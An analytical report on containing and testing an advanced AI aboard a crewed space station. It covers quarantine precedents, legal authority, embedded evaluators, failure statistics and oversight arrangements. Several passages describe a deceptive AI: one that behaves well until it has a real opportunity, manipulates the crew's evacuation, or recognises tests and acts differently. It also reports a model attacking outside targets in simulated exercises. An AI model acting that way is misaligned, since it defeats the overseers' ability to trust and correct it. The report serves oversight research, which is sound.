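2. If she gets worse, officials on Earth decide whether to let her return. If they agree, she will probably live, and the crewmates who share her return vehicle will have to come too.
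3. If the officials refuse, the crew decides whether to obey. The return vehicle is docked a few metres away.
4. If the crew leaves anyway, the officials decide whether to send a rescue ship to the capsule.

We can solve a decision tree like this by starting from the last choice. No government would leave astronauts floating in the sea to protect an experiment. The crew knows that, so a refusal from the ground wouldn't keep them aboard. The officials know it too, so refusing would only delay the patient's treatment. The rule would therefore fail at the first serious illness, even if everyone who signed it was sincere.

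The officials might be wrong to give in and bring the patient home. If she has a 50% chance of dying aboard and a 5% chance in hospital, bringing her home saves 0.45 lives on average. If her return has a probability *p* of leading to *N* deaths on Earth, refusing saves more lives on average whenever *pN* is greater than 0.45. For a disaster that killed a million people, *p* would only have to exceed about one in 2.2 million, and anyone who thought the AI too risky to run on Earth could easily believe it was that high. But the officials would almost certainly bring her home, because nobody can measure *p*, while they would know who the astronaut was and that she was ill.

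Space agencies have ended missions early over a single medical problem. NASA (2023) lists a stay on the Soviet station Salyut 7 that was cut short by one man's prostatitis, and in January 2026 NASA brought four people back from the ISS early because of a medical problem.

Isolation is more credible when breaking it is physically difficult. People who winter at the South Pole accept that no plane will come for months, although pilots flew in to collect sick workers in 2016. Taking away a space station's return vehicle would be the equivalent, but a fire could then kill everyone aboard.

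A threat to abandon or destroy the station if the AI got out of control is weaker still. An AI that knew anything about spaceflight would know how far agencies go to save a crew, and would expect them to hesitate. The automatic missiles in Hogan's novel avoid this problem because nobody has to decide to fire them, but the same system on the ISS could have killed seven people in July 2023 because of a power failure in Houston. A long enough delay before firing would prevent such accidents, but it would also give the AI more time. And if the AI found a way to interfere with the radio, it could use the missiles to threaten the crew.

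Agencies are most likely to keep to a rule in an emergency if nobody would die as a result. They can credibly insist that the AI's computer and memory cards stay in orbit, but not that the people stay there too.

### Apollo's quarantine

NASA had to make a similar choice before the first Moon landings, when biologists feared that astronauts might bring home lunar microbes. According to Scoles in *Cosmic luck*, a 1964 scientific conference concluded that quarantine was necessary and futile. It would probably fail to contain a microbe, but it might slow the spread until somebody found a countermeasure.

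NASA's *The Lunar Quarantine Program* describes how a swimmer passed protective suits and masks into the floating Apollo 11 capsule and sponged the astronauts down with iodine solution as they came out. They travelled to Houston in a sealed trailer kept below outside air pressure so that any leak would flow inwards. The laboratory there kept lunar material in airtight cabinets and a vacuum chamber, inside rooms also below outside pressure. The crew stayed in isolation until 21 days after their exposure to the Moon.

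The Apollo quarantine plan made an exception for anyone who became critically ill, whom NASA would have taken to the nearest suitable hospital. Apollo Explorer's online text of the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* adds that this applied whether or not the doctors recognised the illness. NASA would therefore have released the very patient the quarantine was meant to hold. Nobody seems to have objected, which the historian suggests may show how seriously people took the danger from "moon bugs". NASA was at least explicit about its priorities. Its *Biomedical Results of Apollo* lists crew safety first among four medical objectives and preventing contamination of Earth third.

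The quarantine barriers leaked even without an emergency. According to Apollo Explorer, the committee overseeing the quarantine had asked for a filter on the capsule's ventilation valve, but IFLScience reports that the capsule vented into the atmosphere on its way down and the crew opened it at sea. On 1 August a glove in the vacuum system tore, and two technicians went into quarantine. Four days later a leaking steriliser exposed four more. Scoles gives a total of 24 workers exposed in the weeks after the landing. The committee then cleared the astronauts to leave at one in the morning, a day early, but according to Apollo Explorer they walked out four hours before that.

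Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, contrasts these events with NASA's public assurances that its safeguards were impermeable. According to Scoles's summary of his archival work, officials knew that lunar germs could in principle threaten humanity and that the quarantine probably wouldn't stop them. Degroot concludes that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (National Academies, 2002) also judges the quarantine a failure.

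The Apollo quarantine is an imperfect guide to how officials would treat an AI they feared. Most of the people involved thought lunar life very unlikely, so breaking quarantine for a dying astronaut seemed a small risk. Still, NASA had years to prepare and tens of millions of dollars to spend, and it wrote that exception into the plan before anyone was ill. People deciding during an emergency are unlikely to be stricter.

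The end of the quarantine is a better model. According to Apollo Explorer, the committee reviewed the quarantine early in 1970, after two missions had brought back no sign of life, and found it unnecessary. Apollo 14's crew still went through it in 1971. NASA relaxed the rule between missions, based on evidence, so nobody had to make the decision while a patient waited.

### A quarantine station in orbit

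NASA's later *Orbiting Quarantine Facility* (1981), also known as the Antaeus report, describes a plan for a small crewed station where scientists would look for life in samples from Mars before anyone brought them to Earth. The plan is the closest real precedent for using a crewed station as a containment laboratory.

Five people would live in one module and work in another. A third module would supply power, and a fourth, which a visiting ship could replace, would hold supplies and waste. The first barrier around the sample would be a set of sealed cabinets. *Support systems of the orbiting quarantine facility* (1981) describes the second, a combination of equipment and procedures that would separate the laboratory from the rest of the station, and says the laboratory would have its own life support. Space itself would be the third barrier, the only one a building on Earth couldn't have.

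The supplies would have lasted 30 days, so a crew that caught something could have isolated itself in orbit for only a month. Then either a ship would have had to dock with the infected station or the crew would have had to come down. Apollo's biological tests on Moon rocks took 50 to 80 days, so tests that long would have needed at least one delivery even if everyone stayed healthy. The third barrier protects Earth only as long as somebody is willing to keep five sick people behind it, so it lacks credibility for the same reason as a rule against evacuation.

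In 2026 a biologist and a former Pentagon strategist urged NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*. Scientific American reports that the usual objections to doing such work away from Earth are that it would be very expensive and that the laboratory would lack the heavy instruments scientists need. Both objections also apply to an AI on a space station. Its developers would leave most of their processors and colleagues on the ground.

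Bringing a patient home does much less damage to an AI's confinement than to a quarantine. An infected patient takes the infection to the hospital, but the crew can cut power to the computer running the AI and leave it behind. The only information that gets out is what the astronauts carry and remember.

In other respects an AI is harder to contain than a microbe, because it could try to influence whether the crew evacuates. If it gave medical advice, it might play down a serious illness to keep people aboard, or exaggerate a mild one to send them home carrying something that served its goals. Quarantine for an infection can also end once the crew has stayed healthy beyond the longest likely incubation period, because by then they probably aren't infected. There is no comparable test or waiting period to rule out that an astronaut has come home with an idea the AI planted.

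### Who has authority aboard

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 puts governments in charge. Article VI makes a country responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise the companies. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. If an American developer ran a trial on an American station, the United States would therefore answer for it to other countries. Article V requires countries to give astronauts all possible help after an accident or an emergency landing, so a plan to turn away a crew fleeing the station would be legally dubious as well as not credible.

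The partners' 1998 agreement on the ISS divides authority further. Each partner has jurisdiction over the modules it registered and over its own citizens, wherever they are aboard. If an AI in an American module advised a Japanese astronaut on a fault in a Russian module, three governments would have some claim to decide what happened next. Divided control can matter in an emergency, as it did in 2021, when thrusters on Russia's Nauka module fired unexpectedly and nobody in Houston could switch them off.

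The ISS has a commander, who works under a flight director on the ground. The crew's code of conduct lets the commander use any reasonable and necessary means to protect the people aboard, the station and its equipment. She could presumably cut the power to an AI she thought dangerous, whoever owned it. But her powers exist to protect those aboard, which is another reason to expect that the crew's safety would come before Earth's if the two conflicted.

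Private stations would be subject to fewer rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, but its authority doesn't cover what people do in orbit. Congress has also barred it from writing most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft until 2028. An executive order of August 2025 directed the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising activities that no agency clearly covers. NASA can set conditions when it pays for time on a private station, so for now any rules about an AI would most likely come from a NASA contract. A developer that rented a station without NASA would face much less oversight.

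### Which AI rules reach orbit?

Existing AI laws would apply to a model on a station mainly through its developer on the ground. California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Those duties fall on the company, so they should still apply when the model is in orbit. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An accident that destroyed a station and killed its crew of seven would probably meet this definition because of the value of the station, despite the small number of deaths.

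The EU's AI Act is harder to apply. It covers systems sold or put into service in the European Union, and it exempts those built solely for scientific research. A station isn't obviously in the European Union, and the developer in a confined trial could well claim the exemption. Legislators can remove such doubts, as Congress did in 1990 when it explicitly extended American patent law to American spacecraft.

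In September 2026, leading American developers also signed an accord at the White House and committed to using independent auditors. The accord is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

None of these rules specifies when people aboard should switch an AI off. Article VI provides the best legal basis for such a requirement, because a government that has to supervise a private station can attach conditions about the AI to its permission. This wouldn't require a new treaty, but some agency would need the authority and staff to check that the station met the conditions.

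### What became of the promise to embed evaluators

An outside evaluator would be the obvious choice to do the checking, but the developers' recent promises show how hard that is to arrange. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR can't access customer data, privileged legal material or the design of the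 models. The company's other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner is backed by a government that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

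OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, and METR will first study a single training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it learns about models OpenAI uses only internally. The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators can't access the company's internal chat and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees may now hesitate to talk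 to evaluators.

METR's record suggests that outsiders can still be useful. In May, METR (2026) published its view that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

Some outside evaluators are more independent than others, though. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concedes that the need for good working relationships affected which redactions its staff fought. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less independent because Anthropic pays it directly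 and the two already run a joint business group.

### Comparing the overseers

| Overseer | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Power to stop the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | See it work all day; know little about its internals | Low, since they live with it and may like or need it | Seconds | A breaker within reach |
| Ground control | Knows the station better than anyone | Fair, but wants the mission to succeed | Seconds to minutes, while the link works | Only with a remote power switch that the AI can't affect |
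| Developer | Knows the model better than anyone | Very low | Hours or days | None aboard, except by asking the agency |
| Independent evaluators | As much as the developer and agency let them see | Highest of the four, but they depend on others for access | Weeks or months | None, unless a contract gives it to them |

The crew have the most power to act, but they are also the least protected against persuasion by the AI. They should always be able to stop it, but they shouldn't decide on their own to give it more access, because it has had months to persuade them. A panel on the ground that has never talked to the AI would be better at making that decision. The panel should work from measurements and from reports that the crew wrote without the AI's help.

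Ground control is the best everyday overseer in low Earth orbit. Its main weakness is that a space agency naturally wants to keep a mission going. The developer should explain the model to everyone else but have no vote, because it may have spent heavily on the trial and want favorable results. It also shouldn't be able to keep the AI running if anyone objects.

Evaluators are too slow in their present role. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. At that pace, a problem in the first month of a stay might not become public until the crew was halfway through. Placing an evaluator in mission control seems better than sending one up with the crew. She could read the logs as they arrived and ask the flight director for a shutdown within minutes. An evaluator in the crew would also avoid the delay, but she would depend on the same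 air supply, and perhaps the same AI, as the people she was meant to check.

These overseers work best together if any one of them can stop the AI and all of them have to agree before it gets more access. This leads to many needless stops. If the crew, ground control and the evaluator each had an independent 5% chance a month of stopping the AI needlessly, the chance of at least one needless stop in six months would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A crew can tolerate that if it has a working fallback mode, but otherwise it would soon press the overseers to stop the AI less often.

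### Three specimen arrangements

An agency could write the terms sketched below into a contract or licence. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

The agency that runs the station decides whether to carry the offline assistant, and the commander may switch it off without giving a reason. An evaluator tests the model before launch and after every update. Specialists on the ground check a random sample of its answers. Once they have checked 300 without finding a dangerous one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers are dangerous, and the agency may then let the assistant receive live measurements through a one-way link. If it gives an answer that would have injured someone who followed it, it is again limited to searching manuals until somebody has explained the mistake. An evacuation raises no special problem because the crew leaves the assistant behind.

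**Station operator.** The AI starts by controlling heaters, lights and power to experiments, within fixed limits, and gains access to other equipment one piece at a time. Before each step, it must spend 90 days recording what it would have done, without once proposing a command outside the limits, and the crew must get through a day with the AI switched off without warning. The commander, flight director and evaluator must then all agree. Access automatically drops back one step if the AI tries to exceed a limit, if a command differs from the one a person approved, or if the developer changes the model.

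In an emergency, people may also want to give the AI more power just when they can least supervise it. If a cooling pump fails at night, a tired crew may be glad to let the AI manage every pump aboard. A ban on this would be as hard to enforce as a ban on evacuation. The contract should therefore allow temporary extra access if one person aboard and one on the ground approve it, or two people aboard if the link is down. They must first confirm the fault on an instrument that the AI doesn't control, since an AI that gains powers in emergencies has a reason to report them. The extra access covers only listed equipment, never thrusters or vents, and a timer that the AI can't reset ends it after six hours.

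In the confined trial, the AI controls no life support, and the crew may leave at any time for any reason. Leaving ends the trial. The last person out cuts the AI's power at the breaker, and every memory card that has touched its computer stays behind. The crew's medical records are kept on another machine, so a patient can take her files home. The developer pays the same fee whether the trial lasts six days or six months, so the agency has no financial reason to delay an evacuation.

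An evaluator at mission control reads the logs live, may order a shutdown through the flight director, and must publish the reason afterwards. The agency may widen access only between crews' stays, and only if the evaluator has published a report on the last stay and the government that authorised the station agrees. The agency ends the trial at once if the AI urges anyone to break a rule, if controllers find a signal they can't explain, or if the developer withholds logs.

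Returning astronauts would go home to their families as usual, but for their first ten months on Earth they would take no part in decisions about the AI's future. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's influence faded in about that time. The astronauts would still give evidence to the panel, which would need it to do its work. Agencies could keep this rule in any emergency, because it would only slightly reduce the astronauts' influence and wouldn't put anyone's life at risk.

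The arrangement still lets people carry the AI's ideas back to Earth. A developer that considers even this too dangerous shouldn't put the AI aboard a crewed station, because nobody could be relied on to keep the crew there.

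## What would a safe stay aboard prove, and could it be learned elsewhere?

Under the terms above, an AI gains access to more equipment after a record without trouble. That record is rather weak evidence that the AI is safe, because a station yields few observations and an AI with something to hide could produce the same record as one with nothing to hide.

### Two quiet years

Suppose an AI works aboard for 24 months and nobody sees it do anything harmful. Let *p* be its chance of a harmful failure in any one month. If the months are independent, the chance of *n* quiet months is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record satisfies

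(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact formula. The shortcut, 3/*n*, is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper is titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

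For 24 months without a failure, the exact limit is 11.7% a month and the shortcut gives 12.5%. An AI could therefore go two years without failing even if its failure rate were about 12% a month, and at that rate it would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in the following year. Lowering the limit to 1% a month would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a failure.

These figures hold only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a medical trial reports none. If a station's monitors catch only half of the AI's failures, the limit doubles to about 23% a month. They could easily miss bad advice that nobody followed.

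The months aren't independent, either. A crew that gets used to asking the AI only about pumps will keep doing so, so its sixth month adds little evidence to its fifth. If failures depend mostly on the crew, two years with four crews amount to four trials, and the limit is 53% per stay. If they depend on something fixed in the model's weights, all 24 months are a single trial of that model, and a new version would restart the count.

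### Good conduct in a box

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, describes a deeper difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He argues that people learn little about how someone would treat them from a position of power by watching that person without it. His example is Shakespeare's King Lear, who asks his daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. Two flatter him, then show their contempt once he has given up his power. Similarly, an AI with an ambitious aim might behave well in every test because the testers decide whether to shut it down or release it, then behave quite differently once they no longer have that power.

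An AI aboard a station can't reach a bank or a data centre, any astronaut can cut its power, and officials on Earth will decide later whether to trust it with more responsibility. Even an AI with terrible aims would therefore do best to behave well and mend the pumps. Tighter confinement reduces what an AI could gain from misconduct, which makes its good conduct weaker evidence of good aims. The planners in Hogan's novel gave Spartacus its drones partly for this reason.

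A small calculation shows which doubts a quiet stay can settle. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise analysts who have seen no failures to start from everything they already know. They warn that using the pessimistic 95% limit in later decisions can backfire. Suppose a developer thinks before launch that its AI falls into one of these groups:

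| The AI is... | Chance before the stay | Chance of 24 quiet months | Chance after the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and never fails | 80% | 100% | 88% |
| Careless, and fails in 12% of months | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Patient, and behaves well until it has a real opportunity | 10% | 100% | 11% |

A safe stay would almost rule out that the AI is careless. It would also leave the developer slightly more worried that the AI is patient, meaning that it behaves well aboard while waiting for a better chance to do harm, because a patient AI would pass every time.

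Perfect patience is a demanding assumption, though, because a model would have to keep up the act through tens of thousands of exchanges, and current models slip up. If a patient AI gave itself away in even 2% of months, the developer's 10% would fall to about 7%. Karnofsky also draws a comparison with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who passed for unusually clean while he was doping. Live logs and independent instruments help catch an AI that is already cheating, as Armstrong was, but not one that is still waiting, because it hasn't yet done anything they could detect.

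### How often do models notice a test?

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert actions became rarer, but that the models also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, covert actions increased. Part of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

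Training can greatly raise this awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Li and colleagues also gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. These results measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, so they are weak evidence of how often models wonder unprompted whether they are being tested.

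The rates below come closer to that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the first six, which are based on counts of remarks in the models' written reasoning. The last three come from an Anthropic method, described by Vishwarupe and colleagues, for finding signs of recognition inside the model, whether or not the model mentions it.

| Model and setting | Share with signs that the model suspected a test |
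|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, one setting lower | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests, same lower setting | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra on simulated repeats of OpenAI employees' coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the same repeats | 2.8% |
| Various models on the original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| Claude on a standard coding test | About 26% |
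| Claude on a test of destructive coding | About 16% |
| Claude in real conversations | Under 1% |

Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw in Astra was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because it had only three days for testing and the model showed so much awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

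Some tests are harder for models to recognize. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found signs of awareness in fewer than 5% of responses in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Researchers also disagree about how much this awareness affects what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the OpenAI and Apollo result with work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that a model's remarks about being in a test had little effect on what it then did. When Anthropic suppressed awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse, and results on other tests changed little, as the commentator Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were in a test reduced the bias in their answers in almost every case. A developer therefore can't assume that the effect is small for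 its own model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the effect as

*ED* = *P*_T − *P*_D,

where *P*_T is how often a model does something in settings that look like tests, and *P*_D is how often it does it in ordinary use. If a model schemes in 5% of tests and *ED* is −20 percentage points, it schemes in 25% of ordinary use. They also prove that no average over both settings can reveal the gap. For example, if half of an AI's weeks aboard look like tests to it, a model that misbehaves in 10% of the other weeks has the same record as one that misbehaves in 5% of all weeks.

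### Would a station look like a test?

A model aboard a station might suspect that its surroundings are fake, or that people are watching and will judge it. Being in orbit helps only with the first suspicion, because a real station is hard to simulate. Pumps fail in untidy ways, astronauts get irritable and forget things, and sensor readings stay consistent with one another for months because they all describe the same station.

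In a confined trial, however, the second suspicion would be correct. The AI would be running on a computer with no network, among people who recorded everything it said and avoided certain subjects. Models learn from text that includes HAL, forum debates about AI boxing and quite possibly Hogan's novel, so a capable one would probably recognize its situation without being told. An offline assistant that answers questions about valves has far less reason to suspect anything, so its conduct is better evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. However, it also has fewer chances to do harm.

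An AI that mistook a real station for an exercise could kill someone, because it might act as if the crew's air supply weren't real. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs in which its instructions didn't mention internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which might make its behaviour less alarming. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before they overstepped their authority.

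Agencies could estimate some of the difference without deceiving anyone aboard. OpenAI's coding figures come from replaying part of a recorded task and then letting a new model take over. When a judge model had to pick the real continuation, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers could use six months of station logs to build similar replays on the ground, change the ending, and see what a model does when logging appears to stop. Those replays might be more useful than the uneventful record itself.

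### The case for staged use

Limited use still has some value. Karnofsky contrasts AI safety with car safety, where drivers try a new car in quiet areas first and will probably notice a faulty steering wheel there. Most AI faults would probably show up in limited use too, such as misreading a unit, confusing two valves with similar names, or giving worse advice as a conversation gets longer. A model has no incentive to hide such faults, so they appear in proportion to use.

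A crew might ask about 25,000 questions in six months. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would show up about 25 times, and the developer could correct it after it had misled a handful of trained people. If the developer had released the model to the public first, the same fault would have shown up 100,000 times in 100 million answers. The crew and ground control would also learn practical things, such as which alarms people ignore and how long it takes to run the air system by hand.

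But a small trial misses rare faults. A fault that affects one answer in a million has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in the 25,000 answers given over those six months, although it would appear about 100 times in 100 million public answers. A trial of the same size could also be run on Earth, where a company with 1,000 willing employees could collect 25,000 questions in little more than a day. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, restricting its use inside the company for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. The argument for staged use is a good one, but it only supports starting with a small deployment, which could be on Earth.

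### Other places for the trial

A developer could get many of the benefits of a station from somewhere else:

| Place | Isolation | People at risk | Ease of shutdown | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated station | As good as the computer it runs on | None | Stop the program | Lowest | Fake crew and fake danger, but thousands of repeats |
| Sealed laboratory | Potentially the best, since engineers can design the building around it | One or a few operators, who can leave | A breaker, with nobody's air depending on it | Moderate | Real people, artificial work |
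| Ground habitat | Good if the AI's computer has no network; people still carry ideas out | About four volunteers, who can walk out | A breaker, with help outside the door | Moderate | Real crew and chores, little real danger |
| Uncrewed satellite | Radio only, with nobody to carry anything home | None aboard | By radio, through a receiver that the AI can't alter | High | Real machinery, no crew |
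| Site on the Moon | Radio only, and very far from any help | None if uncrewed | By radio | Highest | Real machinery, no crew |
| Crewed station | Radio can be closed to the AI; people and cards return | Seven | A breaker, if the crew can live without the AI | Very high | Real crew, work and danger |

Researchers can responsibly run the most informative tests only in the simulation. There, they can tell the AI that its crew is about to switch it off, or leave it alone with an open valve. Nobody should do that with seven people aboard, so tests on the real station would have to be gentler, even though it is the most realistic setting.

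A ground habitat such as the simulated Mars base in Houston looks like the best substitute for a space station in the first trials of an offline assistant or station operator. Its crew gets tired, quarrels and needs its equipment to work, but if the AI gives bad advice about a volunteer's chest pain, a doctor can be in the room within minutes. A sealed laboratory suits the confined trial better, because engineers can guard every wall, power cable and memory card, which they can't do on a station where other work continues around the AI.

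An uncrewed satellite would remove the AI's best route to Earth, a crew member returning home, but it would also remove anyone who could cut the power by hand. People on the ground would have to rely on a receiver and a power switch that the AI's software could not reach. The Moon proposal by alby13 adds a useful precaution, a dead man's switch that shuts the AI down unless people keep entering a password. This switch would be safer on a satellite, where a missed password would only interrupt the computing, than on a station whose air system had come to depend on the AI, where a shutdown could kill the crew.

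### Moving AI off Earth altogether

Some people want to go much further and put data centres, mines and factories for AI in space permanently. They argue that this would separate AI from the only planet known to support human life. An AI that could wait might also lose less by expanding elsewhere than by risking a conflict on Earth.

Companies plan to put large amounts of computing in orbit, for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, from the research organisation Forethought, surveys the plans as of spring 2026. Google had announced satellites with its own AI chips, SpaceX had applied to operate up to a million data centre satellites, and a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites had already run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit. Space appeals to these companies because a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy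 as it would at a good site on the ground.

Forethought calculates that launch prices would have to fall from about $1,500 a kilogram to about $250 before solar power in orbit cost the same as off-grid power on Earth does now. At about $50, it would be cheaper than every current source. Without a transformative advance in AI, orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but they could take much or most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. Nobody would replace their broken chips. At the assumed loss of 9% a year, a satellite would lose about 5% of its chips in six months and 38% in five years. A confined AI could therefore run for a crew's whole stay without repairs, which weakens the argument that it would need to keep the crew alive to maintain it.

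Orbital data centres may be harder to steal from than those on Earth, but they would confine an AI poorly because they would exchange data with customers on the ground all day. Copies of the models would remain on Earth, and the satellites would become harder to switch off as more people came to depend on them. Forethought also worries that developers might exploit doubts about whose laws apply in orbit, and that a single launch company, SpaceX, which now also owns an AI developer, could gain a great deal of power.

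Mines and factories would add to the risk. An AI confined to a computer needs people to extend its reach, but one with its own industry could build what it lacked, far from anyone who might object. alby13's post lists this problem, describing an AI that uses lunar soil and ice to become independent. The post is a personal blog written with AI assistance, so it carries little authority, but the worry is sound. The post suggests testing the confinement on weaker systems first. That would reveal flaws in the confinement, but Karnofsky compares this kind of research to testing medicines only on mice, since a weaker AI may be safe only because it can't deceive anyone.

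### What a month with a crew costs

The cost of a trial affects how much we can learn from it, because the money spent on one long stay could have paid for many short ones. The figures here are round assumptions, not actual prices, and show the scale of the difference.

| | Station in orbit | Ground habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 7 | 4 |
| Running cost a year | $3 billion | $8 million |
| Running cost per person per month | $35.7 million | $167,000 |
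| Transport per person per month | $10 million, for a $60 million seat and a six-month stay | Negligible |
| Total per person per month | About $46 million | About $170,000 |

On these assumptions, a month in orbit costs about 270 times as much per person as a month on the ground. That overstates the cost of the trial, because the station would have a crew aboard anyway. If the trial's share were only a tenth of the cost, one six-month stay by seven people would come to about $190 million, enough for 48 six-month stays on the ground, each with four new volunteers.

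If all 48 ground stays passed without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 6% per stay, compared with 95% after one such stay in orbit. Even if the habitat cost five times as much as assumed, the same money would pay for nine crews, and the limit would be 28% if none of their stays had a failure. More crews would not help with the Lear problem, but they would give a much better estimate of how often people follow bad advice.

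A powerful AI would also need a heavy computer. Suppose it draws 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Radiators like those on the ISS shed about 13 watts per kilogram by Forethought's figures, so the computer would need 7.7 tonnes of them, which would cost about $11.5 million to launch at $1,500 a kilogram. Lighter designs might weigh 280 to 590 kilograms, but nobody has yet deployed them at that scale. The same computer could use an ordinary cooling system in Houston.

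### Questions for a real station

Equipment behaves differently in orbit, in ways that an AI trained on manuals and ground tests may not predict. Bubbles stay in water pipes because they don't rise, dust collects on air filters instead of the floor, and radiation corrupts computer memory. An uncrewed satellite could test the AI's hardware against radiation, but only a station has a full life-support system with weightless people using it. For a station operator, practice on the ground can't replace months of shadowing the actual equipment.

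The crew's judgement under real danger is harder to study elsewhere. Volunteers in Houston know that the air outside the door is good, so they may be more or less willing to accept an AI's advice about a scrubber than people who could die if that advice is wrong. Antarctic stations could answer part of this at a small fraction of the cost, since winter staff face real cold, isolation and a long wait for rescue. But the air there is breathable, so these stations couldn't show how people respond to an AI's advice when their air supply depends on it.

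A station would also test the organisations on the ground. A flight director who has rehearsed ordering a shutdown may still hesitate when an expensive mission is behind schedule and the AI has worked perfectly for five months. An evaluator may find that the logs arrive late or that nobody reads them at weekends. The first real disagreement over whether to switch the AI off would show whether the written rules work, which would be useful to know even if the AI had done nothing wrong.
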